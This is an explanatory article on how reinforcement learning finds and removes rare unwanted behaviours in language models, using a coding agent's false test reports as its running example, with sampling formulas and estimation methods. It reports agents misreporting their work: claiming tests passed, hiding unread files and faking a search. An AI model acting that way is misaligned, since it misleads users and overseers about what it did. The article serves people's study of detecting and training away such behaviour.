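# Rare behaviours in reinforcement learning and how many samples it takes to train them away

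## How reinforcement learning treats behaviour it rarely sees

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on scores instead of on examples to copy. The model answers a prompt, a grader scores the answer, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring answers less likely. Developers apply it after the model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus and to imitate sample responses. They use it to improve the model's mathematics and programming, and to remove unwanted behaviour, such as giving out dangerous instructions or making false statements about its own work.

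Unwanted behaviour is harder to train away when it is rare. Training directly penalises only what the model does in the attempts that developers sample and grade. A behaviour that occurs once in ten thousand attempts is seldom among them, and it becomes rarer still as training succeeds.

A coding agent is a language model that edits files and runs commands without a person approving each step. Suppose that in 1 attempt out of 10,000, an agent reports that its tests passed when they failed or it never ran them. The rate is made up, but coding agents are known to make false reports like this. Among false reports that agents later admitted to, *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Zhang, 2026) found that overstated task success was the most common of four categories. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Tosato, 2026) gave file-review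 jobs to twelve models, which left at least one file unread in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the final message misled the user by claiming a full review or not mentioning the unread files. Stricter criteria on ordinary work give much lower figures. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (by a different Zhang, 2026) counted severe overselling of success in 1.8% of 4,788 public coding sessions and 0.1% of 3,627 sessions at the research organisation Transluce. Even 0.1% is ten times the rate in the example, so 1 in 10,000 is best thought of as the rate that remains after a developer has trained away most of the false reports.

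### The training loop

Training starts from a set of prompts. For the coding agent, a prompt might be a bug report with a copy of the software and a suite of tests. An **episode** (also called a rollout or trajectory) is one complete sampled attempt by the model at a prompt. For an agent, it includes every command, every result and the final report to the user.

A language model's output depends partly on chance. At each step, the model computes a number, called a logit, for every token (a word or piece of a word) it could write next. The softmax formula turns the logits into probabilities, and the sampling software draws a token at random according to those probabilities. **Temperature** is a sampling setting that divides the logits before the softmax. Higher values make unlikely tokens more likely to be drawn, while a value near zero means the most likely token is almost always drawn. *Modularized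 Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes this random drawing as the most basic form of exploration in language-model training. Because of it, the same prompt can produce thousands of honest reports and then a false one.

The **rate**, written p, is the probability that an episode drawn from a stated set of prompts and sampling settings shows the behaviour. The definition includes the prompts and settings because changing them can change p a lot. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) took real conversations with older OpenAI models, had a newer model write the next reply, and counted misbehaviour in the results. One type was "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted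 1.7 cases per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, but the rate in actual use was 35.2. Most of that gap seems to come from differences between the simulated and real environments, and comparatively little from the choice of conversations.

A grader then gives each episode a reward. The grader may be a model trained on human preferences, another language model acting as judge, or a fixed rule. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (**RLVR**), a program or answer key decides whether an output is correct. A program could also grade the false test reports by comparing the agent's final message with the test log and reducing the reward when they disagree.

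The grading has to include that comparison. A **penalised sample** is an episode that shows the behaviour and receives a lower reward because the grader recognises it. If the grader checks only whether the code works, the false report does not lower the reward any further. Grading can even reinforce the behaviour, because an evaluator that gives credit for stated success may reward the report and not the work, as Zhang's study of unfaithful reports points out.

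A reward means little until there is something to compare it with. The **advantage** of an episode is how much better or worse it scored than a baseline, and its sign and size set the direction and strength of the update. Some methods train a second network to predict the baseline. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or **GRPO**, does without one. It samples several episodes per prompt and scores each against the others in that group:

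advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the group has eight episodes, and an honest report earns 1 while a false one earns 0. If one of the eight is false, the mean is 0.875 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the false report gets an advantage of about −2.65 and each honest one about +0.38. If all eight are honest, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes that rewards contribute nothing to the update when all or none of a group's samples succeed. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, a false report appears in about one of every 1,250 groups of eight. Real rewards also vary with the quality of the code, so the other 1,249 groups still change the model, but for reasons unrelated to honest reporting.

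Last comes the update itself. In REINFORCE, one of the simplest algorithms of this family, each sampled episode contributes the term

(r − b) × ∇ log p(output | prompt)

where r is the reward, b the baseline and p(output | prompt) the probability that the model gives to that output. (This p belongs to one particular output. The rate adds up the probability of all outputs that show the behaviour, averaged over prompts.) The symbol ∇ stands for the direction in parameter space that raises the log-probability fastest. A positive advantage moves the parameters that way, a negative one moves them the opposite way, and GRPO adds limits on the size of the step. Then the loop begins again with fresh episodes from the changed model.

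Two features of the training loop make rare behaviour harder to remove. First, training is **on-policy**, meaning it uses only episodes produced by the current version of the model, whereas off-policy methods can also reuse episodes from earlier versions or other models. The penalties therefore stop when the model stops producing false reports. Second, developers commonly add a **KL penalty**, a term that lowers the reward as the model's output distribution moves away from that of a reference model, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. This keeps the text fluent and varied and discourages the model from exploiting flaws in the grader. But the reference model produces false reports at a higher rate, so the KL penalty also weakly opposes their removal.

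### Why an episode has to appear before training can penalise it

An output that the model never produced has no term in the update. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) points out that a low-reward output therefore loses probability directly only if the model samples it. The paper also names two indirect ways an unsampled output can become less likely.

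Training can lower the probability of a behaviour it has never sampled, because the probabilities of all possible outputs to a prompt sum to one. When training raises the probability of the good episodes it has sampled, the probability of other outputs must fall. The false report may be among them, but nothing targets it specifically, and the decrease may instead affect any of the many harmless ways of finishing the task. When honest reports already make up 99.99% of the total, there is also little probability left to take from other outputs.

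The other route is generalisation. All of a model's outputs depend on the same parameters, so penalising a false report about one test suite can also make a false report about another less likely. Developers mostly hope for this route, but how far the effect extends differs between behaviours and has to be measured.

Neither route guarantees that a behaviour is gone once it stops appearing. The softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so in theory every model can produce every text. **Support** strictly means the outputs a model can produce, which would include every text, so in practice it refers to those that appear within a stated number of samples. Work on mathematical ability uses a measure based on the same idea, **pass@k**, which is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. A model may fail a problem on nearly every try and still solve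 it at least once in a thousand. Similarly, the agent's false report will probably be missing from 100 episodes but will almost certainly appear in 100,000.

### Three kinds of rarity

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) introduced the **elicitation probability**, the chance that a particular prompt produces the behaviour when the model is sampled on it. A rate of 1 in 10,000 is the mean of this probability over a set of prompts. Very different sets of probabilities can have the same mean, so telling them apart requires the probabilities for individual prompts.

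In the diffuse case, every prompt has the same 1 in 10,000 chance of ending in a false report. In the concentrated case, nearly all prompts are safe and a few carry a high risk. For example, the agent might give false reports only when the test suite runs so long that the command times out. If the command times out on 1 prompt in 5,000, and the agent then gives a false report half the time, the overall rate is again 1 in 10,000.

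A developer needs to sample several episodes per prompt to tell a diffuse behaviour from a concentrated one. With eight episodes per prompt, the diffuse behaviour appears in about 1 group in 1,250, almost always as a single false report. The concentrated one appears in about 1 group in 5,000, with around four false reports out of eight. The total number of penalised samples is the same. To find more of them, a developer can look for unusual outputs on ordinary prompts if the behaviour is diffuse, or for the prompts that trigger it if it is concentrated.

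In practice, a behaviour is often rare on many prompts and more likely on a few. Jones and colleagues found that many prompts have a small but nonzero probability of eliciting a behaviour, including attempts to extract dangerous information that the model refuses nearly every time. They also found that much of the risk often comes from the few prompts with the highest probabilities. The low probabilities can still matter because they add up over enough prompts, even when no single prompt is dangerous.

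In the remaining case, the behaviour also goes unseen in training, but for a different reason: the training prompts don't elicit it. Suppose the agent misreports only when it relies on a remote testing service that goes down halfway through, and no training task uses such a service. The elicitation probability is then practically zero on every training prompt, and so is the overall rate of false reports in training. Even a thousand times as many episodes from the same prompts will contain no false report to penalise.

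Williams and colleagues run into both limits in their simulations. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not show up in a simulation of 1 million. This is a shortage of samples, which a larger or better-targeted sample would fix. But if a new tool or ability causes a failure that old conversations do not trigger, even deliberately skewing the sample towards likely failures may not be enough. The developer has to add the missing situation to the prompts, which makes the behaviour an ordinary concentrated one, or hope that generalisation covers it. Estimating a rate, waiting for samples and penalising them can work only on diffuse and concentrated behaviour. A count of zero in a million training episodes is equally consistent with a very rare behaviour and an absent trigger.

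### Why a small rate matters

People sent ChatGPT over 2.5 billion messages a day by mid-2025, according to the United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. The service had over 700 million weekly users then, and Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* (2026) has since put its active users at 1.2 billion. Most of those messages are not coding tasks, but they show how often rare failures can occur at high volume. At 2.5 billion messages a day, a failure with a rate of 1 in 10,000 happens 250,000 times a day, and a one-in-a-million failure happens 2,500 times.

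Tests before release are far smaller. Jones and colleagues put the usual evaluation set at hundreds to thousands of queries, which is too few to reliably show the agent's false report. Much larger tests also have a limit, and OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives about 1 in 200,000 messages as the lowest frequency its simulations could be expected to measure.

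How much a rare behaviour matters depends on the harm each case does. A false test report that the user notices takes time to deal with. Zhang's study of unfaithful reports found that dealing with one took an average of 4.3 further user messages and nearly 13 minutes. If nobody notices that a report is false, broken code can go into use, or the next agent that picks up the work can be misled. If one case would be a catastrophe, even a rate of 1 in 10 million may be too high.

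Someone who sets out to remove the agent's false reports therefore has to answer these questions, roughly in this order:

1. Do the training prompts bring the behaviour out at all, and if so, at what rate and in how many episodes before enough cases turn up?
2. How far does each penalised sample lower the rate, and how many will it take to reach an acceptable one?
3. Can reinforcement learning take the behaviour out of the model, or does it only make rarer something the base model could already do?
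4. Which temperature, group size and other sampling settings will bring out more cases without spoiling the rest of the training?
5. If waiting is still too slow, how can one produce the behaviour on purpose, in a form close enough to the natural one for the penalty to carry over?
6. Will penalties on the sampled cases also remove the cases that nobody sampled?
7. What test would show that the behaviour has gone, and that it stays gone after further training and in real use?

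## Estimating the rate and how many episodes will show the behaviour

Before trying to train away the coding agent's false test reports, a developer needs to know how common they are. The direct way is to sample episodes and count the false reports. The developer can then use elementary probability to calculate how many episodes it takes to see a case, the highest rate consistent with seeing none, and how many cases a training run will probably contain. At rates of 1 in a million and below, counting requires a very large number of episodes, so several research groups have looked for ways to estimate a rate without waiting for the behaviour to appear.

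### The counting rules

If an episode shows the behaviour with probability p, it lacks the behaviour with probability 1 − p. For independent episodes these probabilities multiply, so all n episodes lack it with probability (1 − p)^n, and

chance of at least one case in n episodes = 1 − (1 − p)^n

At the agent's rate of 1 in 10,000, the chance of seeing the behaviour at least once is 9.5% in 1,000 episodes, 63% in 10,000 and 95% in 30,000. The chance for 10,000 episodes is only 63%, even though they contain one case on average, because some samples of that size contain two or three cases and others contain none. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gets this wrong in a footnote. For a million queries a day and a one-in-a-million failure, it equates the chance of at least one failure with the number of queries times the failure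 rate, n × p, which is 1. There would be one failure a day on average, but 37% of days would have none. The product n × p approximates the chance only when it is well below 1.

To find how many episodes give a 95% chance of seeing a case, set (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solve for n:

n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 ÷ p

This works because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. A 99% chance takes about 4.6/p episodes.

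Solving the same equation for p shows that if the behaviour never appears in n episodes, its rate is below about 3/n at 95% confidence. If the rate were 3/n or higher, a sample of that size would contain no cases at most 5% of the time. A test of 1,000 episodes with no cases therefore shows only that the rate is below about 0.3%, which is 30 times the agent's actual rate. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 episodes with no cases.

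The upper bound on the rate is different from a best guess. Williams and colleagues needed a guess above zero even for behaviours they never saw, so they estimated the rate as (K + ½) ÷ (N + 1) for K cases in N samples. For 700,000 samples with no cases, this gives 0.07 cases per 100,000, while the 95% upper bound is 0.43. A developer who quoted the guess as the upper bound would understate the bound about sixfold.

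One case proves the behaviour exists, but measuring its rate takes many more. With k cases, the standard error is roughly 1/√k of the estimated rate, or 32% for 10 cases and 10% for 100. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that measuring a rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of 1 in a million takes about 10 million runs, in which 100 cases are expected.

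Auditors need even more cases to find failures that nobody has thought of, because they can easily overlook a single odd episode. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would catch any new type of misbehaviour that appeared at least 10 times. They allowed for up to ten new types and wanted at most a 5% chance of missing any, which allows a 0.5% chance of missing each one. With about 700,000 samples, the audit meets this standard for behaviours that occur at a rate of at least 1 in 35,000. At exactly that rate, the sample contains 20 cases on average and has a 0.5% chance of containing fewer than 10.

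### What a training run contains

Take a training run of 1,000 steps, with 256 prompts a step and 8 episodes a prompt. It produces 1,000 × 256 × 8 = 2,048,000 episodes. If the rate stayed constant throughout, the run would contain the following:

| Rate | Expected cases | How often a case turns up | Chance of no case at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,048 | about two every step | practically zero |
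| 1 in 10,000 | 205 | every 5 steps | practically zero |
| 1 in 100,000 | 20 | every 49 steps | practically zero |
| 1 in 1 million | 2 | every 490 steps | 13% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.2 | every 4,900 steps | 81% |

If the behaviour occurs in 1 in 10 million episodes, the run will most likely contain no cases to penalise. A 95% chance of seeing at least one case would take 30 million episodes, or about 15 such runs. Doubling the group size doubles the expected number of cases, but it also doubles the number of episodes to run.

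The actual count varies around the expected count, with a standard deviation of about the square root of the expected count. A run that should contain 20 cases will typically have between 16 and 25, while one that should contain 2 may well have none or five. Successful training also lowers the rate, so the expected counts in the table are maximums unless training makes the behaviour more common.

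The developer usually estimates the rate from a pilot sample, which adds more uncertainty. Suppose a pilot of 30,000 episodes contains three false reports. The best estimate is 1 in 10,000, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 in 48,000 to 1 in 3,400. The forecast for the training run then ranges from 42 to 600 cases.

### Graders that miss cases or raise false alarms

The estimates so far assume that the grader recognises and penalises every false report. If it recognises only 80% of them, the 205 cases expected at a rate of 1 in 10,000 yield 164 penalised samples, and the other 41 earn the same reward as honest reports. A 95% chance of at least one recognised case then takes 3/(0.8p) episodes, and if the grader flags nothing in n episodes, the 95% upper bound on the rate is 3.75/n instead of 3/n. A grader that recognised no false reports would flag nothing, however common they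 were.

False alarms do more damage when the behaviour is rare, because there are so many honest episodes to misjudge. If r is the share of real cases that the grader recognises and f is the share of honest episodes that it wrongly flags, then

share of episodes flagged = r × p + f × (1 − p)

Suppose r is 80% and f is only 1 in 1,000. Over the whole run, the grader flags 164 false reports and about 2,048 honest ones, so 93% of the penalties for false reporting fall on honest episodes. If the grader wrongly flags one report in a group of eight otherwise identical honest reports, that report receives an advantage of −2.65, which was meant for a false report.

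In principle a developer can correct the measured rate by rearranging the formula:

p = (share flagged − f) ÷ (r − f)

In this example the grader flags 0.108% of episodes. Subtracting false alarms at the true rate, f = 0.1%, gives the correct estimate of 1 in 10,000, but a developer who mistakenly put f at 0.108% would get an estimate of zero. Measuring f precisely enough, to a standard error of 0.001 percentage points, would take about 10 million episodes already known to be honest.

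Checking the flagged episodes again, by hand or with a second grader, takes much less work because there are only about 2,200 of them. This removes the false alarms but does not find the 41 missed cases, which are among two million unflagged episodes, or about 1 in 50,000. It therefore makes sense to start with a grader that flags too many episodes and follow it with a stricter check.

Williams and colleagues note that their published rates come from fixed graders, which they had validated but which may still make mistakes. Using the same grader before and after release makes the two rates comparable, but both can be wrong in the same direction. They add that graders often depend on the model's written reasoning to detect deception. On public chat data, their forecasts of misaligned behaviour were off by an average factor of 2.5 when the grader could read that reasoning and 3.1 when it could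 not, though the difference was not statistically significant.

### When an average hides a few bad prompts

Suppose one prompt in 1,000 leads the agent to make a false report 10% of the time and the other prompts never do, so the overall rate is 1 in 10,000. A random test set of 1,000 prompts then has a 37% chance of containing none of the prompts that cause false reports, since 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37. If it contains none, running each prompt more times does not help. The developer could run every prompt 100 times, see no false reports in 100,000 episodes, and conclude from the 3/n rule that the rate is below 1 in 33,000, when the true rate is about three times as high.

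The rule fails here because it assumes independent episodes, and each prompt accounts for 100 of these. Running 100,000 different prompts once each would produce ten cases on average, and no case only about once in 22,000 such tests. With m prompts and k episodes per prompt, the variance of the estimated rate is

V ÷ m + W ÷ (m × k)

where V is the variance of the elicitation probability between prompts and W is the average variance of a single episode's outcome on a given prompt. More episodes per prompt reduce only the second term. In this example V is about 0.00001, so a test of 1,000 prompts has a standard error of at least 0.0001, as large as the rate itself, however often the developer repeats each prompt.

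The same problem can affect training. If the run of 2,048,000 episodes draws on only 1,000 different prompts, there is a 37% chance that none of them is bad. The run would then contain no false reports, instead of the 205 predicted in the table.

A developer can deal with this by testing many prompts once and then repeating some of them. The first step estimates the average rate and finds some cases. Running each prompt that produced a case another 100 times then shows whether the behaviour is concentrated on certain prompts. A prompt that elicits the behaviour 10% of the time will produce about ten more false reports. If the behaviour is equally likely on every prompt, there is only a 1% chance of seeing another in those 100 runs.

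Language models' failures can be concentrated on particular inputs, at least in mathematics. Kim and colleagues varied the names and numbers in templates for school word problems to make about 100,000 versions of each. In three cases, a single value accounted for most of the failures on a template. For OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b, 82% of the failures on one template occurred when a certain fraction was 2/7. A single value also accounted for 86% of a Qwen model's failures on a template, and 81% of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's. These results probably overstate the concentration, because the researchers counted a failure only if a majority vote over several answers was wrong, which filters out occasional random errors.

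Angell and colleagues sampled five models 10,000 times on each of 313 harmful requests and found that many requests had a small chance of producing a harmful answer. The requests used no tricks to get round the models' safety training. When Llama-3.1-8B gave one answer to each request, always choosing the most likely token, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful answer. When it gave 10,000 answers to each request at temperature 1, 74% produced at least one. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. False alarms could inflate these figures, however. A judge that wrongly flagged 1 safe answer in 10,000 would mark 63% of requests as having produced a harmful answer even if the model never gave one.

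The rate also depends on the exact wording of the prompt. When Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase the requests, the probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the estimate for the model Phi-4 was about 1 in a million with the original wording and 19% with one paraphrase. A prompt that looks safe after thousands of episodes may therefore have unsafe close variants.

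### Forecasting the worst prompts from a small test

Jones and colleagues use the differences between prompts to forecast failures that a test has not yet shown. Even when every prompt in a test gets a safe answer, some prompts come closer to failing than others. If the highest elicitation probability grows steadily as the test gets larger, a developer can extend the trend to the number of prompts expected in use. Their procedure has five steps:

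1. Measure the elicitation probability, q, of each test prompt.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln q), which rises with q.
3. Take the ten highest scores and note for each one the share S of test prompts that score at least as high. For the top prompt of 1,000, S is 1 in 1,000.
4. Fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b, to these ten points.
5. For n future prompts, set S to 1/n. The line then gives ψ = −(ln n + b) ÷ a, and q = exp(−exp(−ψ)) converts the score back to a probability.

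The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many draws tends towards one of three families of distributions. One is the Gumbel distribution, for which ln S falls along a straight line at high scores. Jones and colleagues chose it partly by analogy with how models improve with more training and then checked it against data, but it may not fit every behaviour.

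The line implies that −ln q shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has an elicitation probability of 10^−6 and the worst of 1,000 has 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk by a third. Shrinking it by a third twice more gives 10^−2.67 for 10,000 prompts and 10^−1.78, or about 1.7%, for 100,000. So we can test 1,000 prompts, find none that fails more than once in 10,000 tries, and still predict that the worst of 100,000 will fail about once in 60.

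The same extrapolation gives three kinds of forecast. One is the elicitation probability of the worst prompt. Another is the share of prompts above a chosen threshold, such as 50%. The third is the chance that at least one of n prompts produces the behaviour when the model answers each once:

1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂) … (1 − qₙ)

This is the counting rule again, with a separate probability for each prompt.

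For their main experiments, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. They fitted the line to between 100 and 1,000 prompts and forecast how bad the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 others would be. They computed the probability that the model would write one particular sentence containing the dangerous information, because measuring very small probabilities by sampling answers would take more compute.

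On average, the forecasts for the worst prompt were wrong by 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was wrong by 2.4 orders. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 prompts to 90,000. If the 72% and the average error cover the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The forecasts tended to overestimate the risk, which is the safer error. They underestimated it 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

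The average error was between 1.2 and 1.5 orders of magnitude with 1,000 test prompts, and mostly around 2 with 100. Forecasts of the share of prompts above a threshold were more accurate, with an average error of about 0.8 orders of magnitude, compared with more than 3 for the bell curve.

Measuring the probability of one fixed sentence misses every other way of giving the same information, which Angell and colleagues also criticise. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment in which they sampled 100 or 500 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 prompts and checked them for a keyword. Forecasts for the worst prompt were off by only 0.17 orders of magnitude on average, but the probabilities were also much higher, which makes them easier to forecast. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would fail more than half the time.

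Because the line is fitted to only ten points, an unusual test set can change its slope a lot. The forecasts also assume that future prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts, and Jones and colleagues checked them over at most three orders of magnitude. For the coding agent, the greater danger is a trigger that makes some prompts unlike the rest. In the timeout example, where the risk lies in 1 prompt in 5,000, a test of 1,000 prompts contains no such prompt 82% of the time. The ten highest scores then all come from ordinary prompts, and extending their trend doesn't reveal the risk from timeouts.

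### Estimating rates too low to count

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) began research on estimating very low probabilities in language models. It defined the problem as estimating how often a model's output has some property, over a stated distribution of inputs, when random sampling will almost never find a case. Counting cases in a random sample fails because the count is nearly always zero, whether the true probability is 10^−10 or 10^−20.

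Researchers tested several methods of estimating the probability of rare events on small models with one, two or four layers. The inputs were eight kinds of random token strings, such as strings of Spanish words or pieces of computer code, and the rare event was that the model rated a particular token as the most likely to come next. The researchers ran more than 4 billion inputs (2^32) so that they could count events with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each method then had to estimate the same probabilities with only 65,536 runs of the model (2^16).

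Their more accurate methods used **importance sampling**, which draws inputs from a distorted distribution where the event is common and then corrects for the distortion:

estimated rate = average of [case (1 or 0) × original probability of the input ÷ distorted probability]

If the distorted distribution draws an input 1,000 times as often as the original one does, each event from that input counts as a thousandth of an event. The estimate is right on average as long as the distorted distribution covers every input that can produce the event. If it rarely samples some of them, the estimate will usually be too low and occasionally far too high.

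Importance sampling still requires finding inputs that cause the event, which is sometimes impractical. Wu and Hilton therefore also tried activation extrapolation, which uses the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing an output. One version splits each recorded activation into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 real samples into more than 4 billion artificial ones, some of which may produce the event even if no real sample did. This version did better than plain sampling but worse than importance sampling, and it can be biased because uncorrelated parts are not always independent.

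Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, return to the same models and events with a new method and a different way of scoring estimates. Their method reaches the rare event in stages:

1. Fit a probability distribution to the model's activations and draw a population from it.
2. Score each activation by how close the target token is to becoming the most likely one.
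3. Set a threshold that only part of the population passes, and record the share that passes.
4. Discard the rest, copy the survivors and make small random changes that keep them above the threshold.
5. Repeat with higher thresholds until the target token comes out on top, then multiply the recorded shares.

For example, if one in ten activations passes at each of six stages, the estimated rate is one in a million, even though no stage involves an event rarer than one in ten.

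Parulekar and Liu's scoring rule can handle estimates of exactly zero, which importance sampling often returns for the rarest events. The score that Wu and Hilton used treats a zero as infinitely wrong, so they first adjusted each method's outputs using the known true probabilities, which a developer facing a new behaviour does not have. Parulekar and Liu's rule gives zero a large but finite penalty and lets the user choose how much more heavily to penalise underestimates than overestimates.

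The best method depends on how underestimates and overestimates are weighted. When the two were penalised about equally, Parulekar and Liu's method beat all the earlier ones on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalised much more, Wu and Hilton's activation method did best because it tends to overestimate. Someone checking for a catastrophic failure might prefer that bias, but someone deciding how many episodes to run would want the more balanced estimate, because overestimating the rate leads to running too few.

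The reference values in these tests are themselves uncertain at the low end. At a probability of 1 in a billion, 4 billion samples contain only about four cases, so by the 1/√k rule the true value is known only to within about 48%. The larger limitation is that the tests use models with one to four layers, random tokens and a single output token, which is very different from an agent making a false report. Some of the activations that the new method reaches may not correspond to any possible text.

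Other recent work applies importance sampling to larger models. Kim and colleagues first draw word problems at random, then favour the names and numbers that appear in failures, and repeat. In the best case, this needed 156 times fewer runs than uniform sampling to reach the same precision. But the procedure cannot adapt until a failure has occurred, and they left out combinations of model and template that produced too few failures.

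Angell and colleagues keep the prompt fixed and change the model instead, adding a vector to its activations that makes harmful answers more likely. They then weight each answer by its probability under the original model. The method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. It requires access to the model's weights and some examples of the behaviour.

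Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that, for a very rare behaviour, those examples may be the hardest part to get. Their method trains an altered copy of the model to produce the event, using a score that rises as the output gets closer to it and a penalty that keeps the copy from drifting too far from the original. For a set of events with probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even when training the copy was included. Those events concerned the presence of particular tokens, for which such a score is easy to write. A score for a behaviour like claiming to have run tests that never ran would be harder to write.

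Developers without access to a model's weights can also estimate a rate in stages, using only prompts and responses. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) did this for excessively long and repetitive answers in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, with as few as 200 evaluations per estimate. Length and repetition come in degrees, so each stage can select the more extreme responses. To apply the method to false test reports, developers would first need a similar scale, such as how far the final message departs from the test log. The prompts in the study were artificial, and the estimates varied substantially with how the prompts were generated, so Eshra and colleagues warn against treating the estimates as rates in real use.

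Most evidence that these estimators work comes from single tokens, short answers or simple properties of the output. For agents that issue hundreds of commands in one episode, counting is still better supported. Williams and colleagues replayed about 120,000 internal coding sessions with simulated tools. When they used the same model as in the original sessions, they found rates of misbehaviour similar to the real ones.

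## How far each penalised sample lowers the rate

A developer who knows the rate of false test reports can forecast how many a training run will produce at first. To forecast the rate at the end of the run, the developer also needs to know how much each penalised sample lowers it. In the simplest model, each tenfold reduction takes about two dozen penalised samples. But each takes ten times as many episodes as the one before, because the samples turn up less and less often.

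### A model with two outcomes

Suppose the agent can end an episode in only two ways, with an honest report or a false one, and computes a logit for each. If p is the rate of false reports, the false report's logit minus the honest one's is the log-odds of a false report, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)). Penalising a false report lowers its logit and raises the honest one's. When false reports are rare, the log-odds is almost equal to ln p, so if each penalised sample lowers the log-odds by the same amount, s, it multiplies the rate by about e^−s. With s = 0.1, each sample cuts the rate by about 9.5%.

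A tenfold reduction takes ln 10 ÷ s penalised samples, which is 23 for s = 0.1. The number is the same for a reduction from 1% to 0.1% as for one from 1 in a million to 1 in 10 million, but the wait is very different. An episode contains a false report with probability p, so each episode lowers ln p by s × p on average, and p itself by s × p². A small fall in p raises 1/p by that fall divided by p². So 1/p rises by s with every episode, whatever the rate, and after n episodes

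1/p(n) = 1/p(0) + s × n

With s = 0.1, this gives:

| Reduction | Penalised samples | Episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 1% to 0.1% | 23 | 9,000 |
| 0.1% to 0.01% | 23 | 90,000 |
| 0.01% to 0.001% | 23 | 900,000 |

The formula assumes that p is small, but even at 1% the approximation changes the first figure by less than 0.3%.

The previous section's example run had 2,048,000 episodes, and 205 of them would contain a false report if the rate stayed at 1 in 10,000. With s = 0.1 the rate falls as training goes on, and the run yields only about 31:

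| Rate at the start | Rate at the end | Expected penalised samples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 205,000 | 76 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 215,000 | 31 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 305,000 | 11 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1.2 million | 2 |
| 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10.2 million | 0.2 |

An agent that starts with false reports in 1% of episodes ends up with almost the same rate as one that starts at 1 in 10,000. The run adds 204,800 to 1/p in both cases, so the final rates are 1 in 204,900 and 1 in 214,800. A behaviour that starts at 1 in a million hardly changes, because the same addition only raises 1/p from 1,000,000 to 1,204,800.

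A second run of the same length would lower the agent's rate of false reports from 1 in 215,000 to 1 in 420,000, with about seven more penalised samples. Getting from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million takes 9.9 million episodes, or nearly five runs, but only 46 of those episodes contain a false report. Producing the behaviour deliberately would make the job short, because the developer could obtain the 46 false reports without waiting for them.

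The formula describes the average decline. In an actual run, the rate stays level between cases and drops by 9.5% at each one. Once the rate reaches 1 in 215,000, a case turns up only about once in 105 steps, so two runs with the same settings can end at noticeably different rates. A grader that misses some cases slows the decline in proportion. If it recognises 80% of false reports, the average effect of a false report falls from 0.1 to 0.08, and every reduction takes 25% more episodes.

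The formula also applies when the behaviour is concentrated on a few prompts, provided that a penalty on one of those prompts carries over to the others. If false reports occur on only one prompt in 1,000, but with a probability of 10% on those prompts, the overall rate is one in 10,000. Compared with the same rate spread evenly over all prompts, only a thousandth of the episodes matter, but each of those is 1,000 times as likely to yield a penalised sample, so the two effects cancel out.

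### Rewarded behaviour grows slowly and then fast

The same arithmetic runs in reverse when a rare behaviour earns extra reward. Suppose the grader believes the agent's false reports and scores them above honest reports of failure. Each one then raises the log-odds by s, and

1/p(n) = 1/p(0) − s × n

With s = 0.1, the rate takes 90,000 episodes, or 44 steps of the example run, to rise from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. After the first 50,000 episodes it has only doubled, to 1 in 5,000, which a routine test of a few hundred prompts would almost certainly miss. The next two tenfold rises, to 1% and then 10%, take fewer than five steps together. A developer who waits for the behaviour to become noticeable may have only a few steps left to react.

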